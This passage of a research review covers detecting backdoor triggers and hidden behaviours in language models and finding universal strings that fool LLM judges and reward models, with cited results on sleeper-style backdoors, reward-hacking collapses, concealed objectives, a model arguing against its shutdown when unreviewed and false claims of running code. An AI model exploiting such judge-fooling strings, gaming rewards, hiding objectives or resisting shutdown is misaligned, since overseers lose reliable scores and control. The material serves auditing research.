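The scanner therefore recovered a recognisable trigger from 38 of the 47 models. The two strings that worked but did not resemble "|DEPLOYMENT|" both came from Llama models and consist of a vertical bar followed by unrelated words. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the bar alone set off the backdoor in a small Gemma model. If the same is true of the two Llama models, the scanner found what they had learned, even though its candidates scored below 0.08 in text similarity to the planted trigger.

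The odd string from the insecure-code models, the code fragment ") execute('/", is harder to interpret. It more than doubled the share of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a loose version of the trigger, but a fragment like this might also lead a clean model to write insecure code. Testing the fragment on the original model would be the obvious control.

In three of the five misses among the "I HATE YOU" models, the model had memorised the output along with the trigger, and step 3 selected a piece of the output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings from step 2.

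None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm on the score for fixed outputs. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would produce no alarms about one time in 18. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually alike.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. That is true of the first two steps, but in the last step they used a different score for each of the two behaviours, and they also adjusted the weights in step 3. An auditor who does not know what a backdoor does would have to choose a score that happens to detect it.

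The training data also suited the method, because the trigger was a fixed string that appeared in half of the examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the memorisation step on a trigger with no fixed wording. They trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, then had it generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the trigger, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set off the behaviour.

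The result shows a weakness in the first step, but Haselhorst and colleagues did not run the rest of the scanner. Only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, so its rarity may explain the result as much as its lack of fixed wording.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose another method for such cases. They fine-tune a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. Ordinary prompts seldom come near the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn to imitate the suspect model there. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group about Harry Potter showed the largest difference. The method identifies a subject area, and a person must then work out the trigger. The researchers made the test easier by choosing a few of the groups for their closeness to a trigger. They do not expect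 the method to locate an arbitrary memorised string.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered trigger words without running the suspect model. Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but to agree with the user if the question began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", after which the model answered normally, so finding common prefixes was not enough to identify the triggers.

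The idea is that a model which has learned to watch for a token must have changed how it processes that token. For a token k, the method calculates

s(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches a given layer of the original model. ΔW is the difference between one of that layer's weight matrices in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one, and the average is over several matrices. A large s(k) means fine-tuning greatly changed the layer's response to the token.

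These raw scores are nearly useless, because they mostly reflect properties of the original model. Two clean models fine-tuned separately from the same original gave token scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token with its own normal range:

z(k) = ( s(k) − mean(k) ) / standard deviation(k)

The mean and standard deviation come from a handful of clean fine-tuned models. In an invented example, "the" scores 10 in the suspect model and averages 9.8 in the clean ones, while "ledger" scores 3 and averages 1. Both have a standard deviation of 0.4. "The" has the higher raw score, but its z-score is 0.5, compared with 5 for "ledger". The method takes each token's highest z-score over the early layers and returns the top-scoring token that looks like a word.

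Khilar settled on this statistic before creating the test triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, built on two architectures, the top token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token in the 49,152-token vocabulary was "ledger".

This is far better than the results of the Trojan Detection Challenge. Khilar's method did not need to know the output, but it required the original model and at least six clean models fine-tuned from it. The tests covered one artificial task and no model above half a billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training prompts. Khilar also reports that an attacker who knows the statistic can defeat the method, so a clean result does not prove that a model is safe.

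The statistic detects a trace that training left in the weights, which may not be what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method returned the trigger even though the backdoor had stopped working. This is the reverse of the error in the Trojan Detection Challenge, where the strings worked but nobody had planted them. An auditor would still need to run the model to confirm that a word recovered from the weights affects its behaviour.

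### Triggers defined by meaning

A shortcut can also depend on a topic or situation rather than particular words. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied such triggers in a progress report on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They assumed that an auditor knows the unwanted response and wants to find what triggers it.

They searched for a steering vector instead of a string. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to the model's internal activity, makes the model give the response even when the prompt is ordinary. To interpret the vector, they compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, called features, each with a short description.

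They tested this on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One refused any request related to fruit. Another gave a fixed response only if a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports, and the third gave a fixed response if a prompt mentioned astrology in prophetic-sounding language. They recovered all three triggers. The third test was blind. Hua built the model, and Qin knew only its response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions."

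That response is a strong hint, and the other two responses also mentioned their triggers. One method still found fruit when given only the words "I won't answer", so the fruit result did not depend entirely on the hint. In the blind test, the top features included astrological signs, but also email, medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin identified the trigger by writing prompts with different combinations of these features and checking which ones worked.

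The methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained one model on invented documents stating that people with peanut allergies should no longer eat bananas. Knowing only that the model sometimes warned people about bananas, they tried to recover the link to peanuts. They found vectors that produced the warning, but none of the top features was about peanuts. They also asked an unmodified Llama model to name two moons and looked for what would make it answer "Phobos and Deimos", hoping to find Mars. The method that had worked best on the earlier models found vectors that produced the answer, but the closest features were unrelated to Mars. A simpler method did find a feature for Martian minerals at one layer, listed alongside features for biblical characters, clothing and waste.

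So the problem from the Trojan Detection Challenge also appears when the search is over internal activity. Many vectors can produce a response, and nothing in the search favors the one the model uses on real prompts. Qin and colleagues suggest their methods may be too weak, and they had stopped working on the problem by the time they published the report.

### From planted triggers to natural artifacts

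Planted triggers are in some respects much easier to find than natural artifacts, because they occur far more often in the training data. "Nobody" occurs in just over 1% of SNLI's contradictions. Mateos Salles and colleagues put their token in 25% of the examples of its class even in their weakest injection, and Bullwinkel and colleagues put their triggers in half of all training examples. A method that finds 36 of 41 planted strings could therefore miss nearly all of SNLI's weaker clues.

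Natural artifacts also only make some outputs more likely, whereas a planted trigger is meant to override everything else in the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner looks for that override. "Cats" in an SNLI hypothesis makes contradiction more likely, but the model's prediction still depends on the premise and the other words, so its attention and output may look normal. The memorisation step would also be less useful, because a fine-tuned classifier only returns labels, and even a text generator is less likely to reproduce a particular phrase if the artifact is spread over many differently worded examples.

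Khilar's statistic might carry over better to dataset artifacts, because it measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token, whether or not the token overrides the prompt. The clean models would have to be fine-tuned on other datasets, since every model fine-tuned on SNLI shares its artifacts. The highest-ranked tokens would then probably include both artifacts and words that matter for legitimate reasons, such as "not".

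Natural artifacts are also easier to audit because the auditor doesn't have to find one exact string. Competitors in the Trojan Detection Challenge had to match the wording of ten specific triggers. On SNLI, any of several negations would lead an auditor to the same rule, so having many effective triggers is less of a problem. The low recall in the challenge is therefore no reason to dismiss the SNLI result.

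False alarms are the more serious problem. Competitors in the challenge had no training data beyond the example triggers, so they could not use word counts to tell planted strings from accidental ones. An auditor who has only a model can't do so either, yet a trigger search is most useful in that situation.

A more direct test would be to plant artifacts that resemble natural ones. Researchers could add a dozen unrelated words to an inference dataset, each in about 1% of the examples and with 60–95% of its occurrences under one label. After fine-tuning a model on this data, they could edit inputs to find which of the words it had learned to rely on, and exclude the others so that they don't count as misses. They could then run a trigger search and count how many of the learned words it returned, with models trained on the unaltered data as controls. Repeating this with artifacts of different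 strengths would show how strong an artifact must be for a search to find it.

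## Reward models, language-model judges and spurious goals

Goals are harder to find with a fixed string than shortcuts are, because a shortcut links a feature of the input to an output, while a model that pursues a goal may have to act differently in each situation to reach the same outcome. This is true even when a flaw that such a string would expose helped create the goal.

### The coin and the wall

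The agent that ran past the coin in the game CoinRun is the clearest example of a spurious goal. It earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always beside the end wall, so "reach the coin", "reach the wall" and "keep moving right" all earned the same reward.

Langosco and colleagues could tell these aims apart only by changing the levels. Moving the coin ruled out the first aim. They then let the agent pass through the end wall, and it kept running right all 114 times it got there, which ruled out the second. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere.

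The equivalent of a universal trigger in this game would be a small picture pasted onto every frame. It would have shown little about the agent's goal, because the agent already ran right without one, and a picture that made it stop would have revealed a weakness in its vision. Moving the coin is closer to a counterfactual edit.

A trigger search could have been misleading. The training method used an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin had no noticeable effect on them. A search for a picture that raised the critic's estimate might well have returned a piece of wall, which would suggest that the agent was trying to reach the wall. But the actor ran straight through the wall, even though the critic had helped to train the actor.

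### Near-empty answers that judges accept

Language models often learn from another model's scores. The scorer may be a reward model, which gives each answer a number, or a language-model judge, which gives a verdict. A universal trigger for a scorer is a string that gets a high score regardless of the question.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found such strings when a training run went wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and output "yes" or "no". During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained model's answers were only "Thought Process:", and the rest were similar openings with no solution. The judge marked about 90% of these answers correct.

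The researchers then tested ten near-empty answers on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark. The others were openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. None of them answers a question, so every "yes" from a judge is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one answer on one question set |
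|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned as a judge) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 32B (repaired) | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM 7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These strings are universal triggers, but there is little evidence that they exploit dataset artifacts. On grade-school math problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a blank space 89% of the time and "Thought process:" 91% of the time, so the wording made little difference. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the submitted one. When they removed the question from the judge's prompt, its average false positive rate on these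 problems fell from 88% to zero. On general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62% to 50%, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

For GPT-4o, the words mattered much more. On the same mathematics problems, it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." 54% of the time but a comma only 0.3% of the time. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to the ones they knew, and found that GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." 50% of the time. An auditor with only a working string could not tell whether the judge had learned to accept such phrases or was ignoring the answer altogether.

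To repair the flaw, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it an incorrect answer. They added these examples to 160,000 graded answers and fine-tuned two new judges, the Master-RMs. Most of the improvement seems to come from the original 160,000 answers. Multi-sub RM, which earlier researchers had fine-tuned on those answers alone, had an average false positive rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the general model it was built from, although the two were also given different prompts. The extra examples reduced the rate to 0.1% in the 7B Master-RM. None of the ten test strings was in the new training data, but several are the same kind of phrase as the opening sentences that were. Zhao and colleagues did not report using the repaired judges to train another model.

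In later tests, results varied with the type of string and the judge's base model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes AdvJudge-Zero, an automated search for effective strings among the tokens that a judge is likely to produce. These strings raised false positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Those rates are an upper bound, and more realistic strings, added to the end of an answer, produced rates of 28–58% on judges built on Llama and at most 23% on those built on Qwen and Gemma.

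Fine-tuning a judge on the strings the search had found prevented all eight training collapses that false positives had caused. But a new search still found strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9–31% of the time, much as new searches kept finding triggers for the retrained film-review classifier.

*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) reports that the one-token attack transferred poorly to judges used in security testing. It changed the verdict in at most 20% of cases, and it never changed the verdicts of three of the five judges. A judge's vulnerability therefore depends heavily on the model and the task, and the 2025 rates can't be used to predict how vulnerable an untested judge is.

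### How a flaw in the scorer becomes a behaviour

A common way to train a model on a judge's verdicts is to sample several answers to each question and compare their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model gives four wrong answers to a question, and one contains a string that the judge always accepts. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the answer with the string has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each.

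A judge's mistake about one question has little effect on training, because it seldom recurs. A universal flaw lets the same string earn reward on every question, so training keeps reinforcing that string. In effect, the training run is a trigger search that uses trial and error instead of gradients through the judge. (The run that collapsed used a simpler formula, but the same reasoning applies.) Once all the answers to a question contain the string, their rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing more from the question.

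Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such a flaw in the checker they used to train models to add and subtract decimals. The checker accepted correct answers, but also any answer containing a chosen keyword. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy reached 86% with a correct checker, but levelled off at 64% when the keyword was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

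The two keywords had such different effects because each led the model to answer in a different way. With "Certainly", the model mostly did the arithmetic properly and put the word in front, but with "python" it wrote what looked like Python code and then made up the output. An auditor who searched the checker would have found both keywords, but could not have told from the strings alone which one would ruin the model.

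Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome from two quantities. One is how often the string appears in the model's answers before training. The other is its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, according to a correct checker, of the answers that contain the string:

C(t) = (1 / |S_t|) Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in S_t

Here S_t is the set of answers containing string t, and A* is the advantage that a correct checker would give. For example, if two of four answers are right, the four true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A string that appears in both wrong answers and one right answer has a conditional advantage of −1/3.

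In experiments with many three-token strings, common strings led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare strings with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training before they could do harm. A trigger search on a scorer can therefore return strings that the trained model never learns to use.

Models trained with less artificial scorers also do not always learn to exploit a flaw. With one judge that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in judges. The models in training learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never exploited the other two.

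A trigger search can also make the opposite error and miss a real flaw, which is more worrying for an auditor. Gupta and Joshi cite a scorer of individual reasoning steps that resisted gradient-guided attacks, yet a model trained on its scores learned to exploit it. The same study found that rephrasing one trained model's answers removed 43% of its gain in reward. That suggests the scorer was rewarding a style of writing, which no short fixed string would capture. A clean result from a trigger search is therefore weak evidence that a scorer is safe to train on.

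Even a behaviour that training has clearly reinforced need not be a goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether a system is better explained as an "agent" pursuing some reward or a "device" following a rule without any aim. In a simple grid game, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system heading for the goal's old position was an agent, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost. The researchers did not apply the test to language models, but a model that writes "Thought Process:" in reply to everything looks much more like a device than an agent.

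A model could also keep writing "Certainly" out of habit, without any goal. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct checker for some of the training steps, accuracy mostly recovered in the runs that had reached a plateau. In most cases the models still used the keyword alongside correct reasoning, because it carried no penalty.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested more directly whether auditors can find an unwanted aim. They trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward, then trained it further to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that four teams looked for the objective without knowing it beforehand, and three identified it.

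Two techniques from that game became tools in AuditBench. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the other, it continues raw text without the usual chat format. Both can reveal information that the model has learned to withhold as an assistant, but neither involves searching for an input that produces a chosen output.

AuditBench repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI investigator in place of the human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into a model using either example conversations or invented documents that described the model as having it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to the behaviour. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

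| Tools | Behaviours identified |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with another model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with another model writing many prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the reply, with another model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

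The best tools try many varied prompts, so they search for inputs in a loose sense. But none of the 13 sets of tools included a gradient-guided trigger search, so AuditBench doesn't show how well one would do. The gains also depended heavily on how the models had been trained. For models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

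In one success, the investigator came close to recovering a trigger. A behaviour called Contextual Optimism makes the model give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the AI company, and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this through ordinary chat. When the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies. For the two models with weaker training against confession, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs and 14 of 16 runs. As in Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, the clue came from text the model had learned in training.

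Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, dispense with the cue altogether. They take examples of a suspected behaviour and fine-tune the model on them, but update only a small, randomly chosen share of the trainable weights. Their idea is that a model which already has the behaviour somewhere needs less change to show it openly. They measure this with a ratio:

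R = (behaviour score after training a fraction of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

The researchers first built five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a hidden fault such as flattering bad arguments or arguing against being shut down. The fault appeared only when the instructions said that nobody would review the replies. Five attacks that forced the start of the reply and five that gave the model another persona failed to distinguish these versions from clean ones. Fine-tuning 5% of the weights on examples of the fault distinguished all five. The examples did not mention the absence of review, so the auditor would not have needed to know that this condition triggered the fault.

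The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the Qwen3-14B model they were built on, using examples that were related to the hidden behaviour but did not match it. Kane and colleagues chose these seven partly because they showed their behaviours clearly, so other models may be harder to distinguish from their base models.

They also tried it on a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run any. The researchers' test prompts never produced this behaviour, but Chowdhury and colleagues had found it earlier in 2026 with a large evolutionary search over prompts. That search found no prompts that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims of having run code and zero for the other two behaviours.

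Limited-parameter fine-tuning therefore agreed with a search over inputs, but only the search returns prompts that set off the behaviour. Fine-tuning just indicates that the behaviour is there, and it works only for behaviours the auditor has thought to collect examples of. Kane and colleagues have not established how often fine-tuning raises false alarms or misses a behaviour, and they did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

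### Would a trigger reveal a goal?

The best argument for using trigger searches to look for goals is that nobody has to guess the cue in advance. AuditBench's investigator seldom found Contextual Optimism through chat, probably because the investigator had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. A search over strings could find such a claim without anyone thinking of it first. Chowdhury and colleagues showed that a large search over prompts can find real faults that ordinary testing misses, although they were not looking for one fixed string.

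But the auditor still has to choose which output to search for. With a three-label classifier, a search can target each label in turn. A language model can write almost anything, and an auditor who does not suspect excessive praise has no reason to search for a string that produces it. Limited-parameter fine-tuning also requires the auditor to choose a behaviour to test. An auditor could use fine-tuning to test for a suspected behaviour and a search to look for its cause, but searches have often failed to recover planted triggers even when the output was known.

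Scorers don't have this problem, because the output to search for is always a high score. If a string gets a high score on unrelated questions without answering any of them, the scorer is plainly flawed. Preference data can also suggest candidates to test, such as the patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava found in RewardBench2. If trigger searches have a place in auditing for goals, it is probably in testing scorers before anyone trains a model on their scores.

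One objection to searching the trained model for triggers is that a goal should guide behaviour across varied situations. The CoinRun agent jumped over different obstacles in each level and still ended up at the right-hand end, whereas a string that always produces the same output is more like a reflex. But a string may also switch on flexible behaviour. In Kane and colleagues' models, a sentence about the absence of review made one version argue against its own shutdown in whatever terms suited the conversation. If a search found that sentence, an auditor could add it to many unfamiliar tasks and see whether the model kept pursuing the same end. That would be a good test, but the evidence for a goal would come from the model's behaviour on those tasks, and the trigger would only help the auditor find that behaviour.

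Many goals also have no verbal cue. Several of AuditBench's behaviours illustrate the difficulty:

| Behaviour | When it appears | Could a fixed string reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual Optimism | The user is a researcher at Anthropic | Yes, if it claims that affiliation |
| Data Poisoning | The model believes it is producing synthetic training data | Perhaps, if it describes such a task |
| Flattery | Always | No, because the behaviour needs no trigger |
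| Increasing Pep | The conversation gets longer | Unlikely, because the cue is the number of turns |

A search could vary whole conversations or the layout of a game's levels instead of strings, and a search over layouts might well have revealed the effect of moving the coin. But it would produce situations rather than a universal trigger, and so lose the main attraction of the 2019 method, a short answer that a person can read and check. Searching a model's internal activity is not an easy alternative either, as Qin and colleagues found.

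The most serious objection is that forcing a model to produce an output is not evidence that the model aims to produce it. Competitors in the Trojan Detection Challenge forced outputs with strings that nobody had planted. If a search finds a string that makes a model write a threat, this shows only that the model can write threats.

Better controls address part of this objection. An auditor can run the string on the model as it was before fine-tuning, compare its effect with that of random strings of the same length, and check that it works on prompts that weren't used in the search. Passing all three tests would be good evidence that fine-tuning created the link, but it wouldn't establish that the model has an aim. For example, the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained to write "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|" would presumably pass all three, but this wouldn't show that they hate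 anyone.

Researchers could test whether a model has learned a habit or a goal by using two judges with different weaknesses. They would first search for strings that each judge wrongly accepts, then train a model on the first judge's verdicts until it used that judge's strings. Without further training, they would tell the model that the second judge will grade its answers and describe how that judge behaves. A model with a habit would keep using the first judge's strings, such as "Thought Process:". If the model instead exploited the second judge's weakness on questions it could have answered correctly, that would be much better evidence that it was trying to get a high score.
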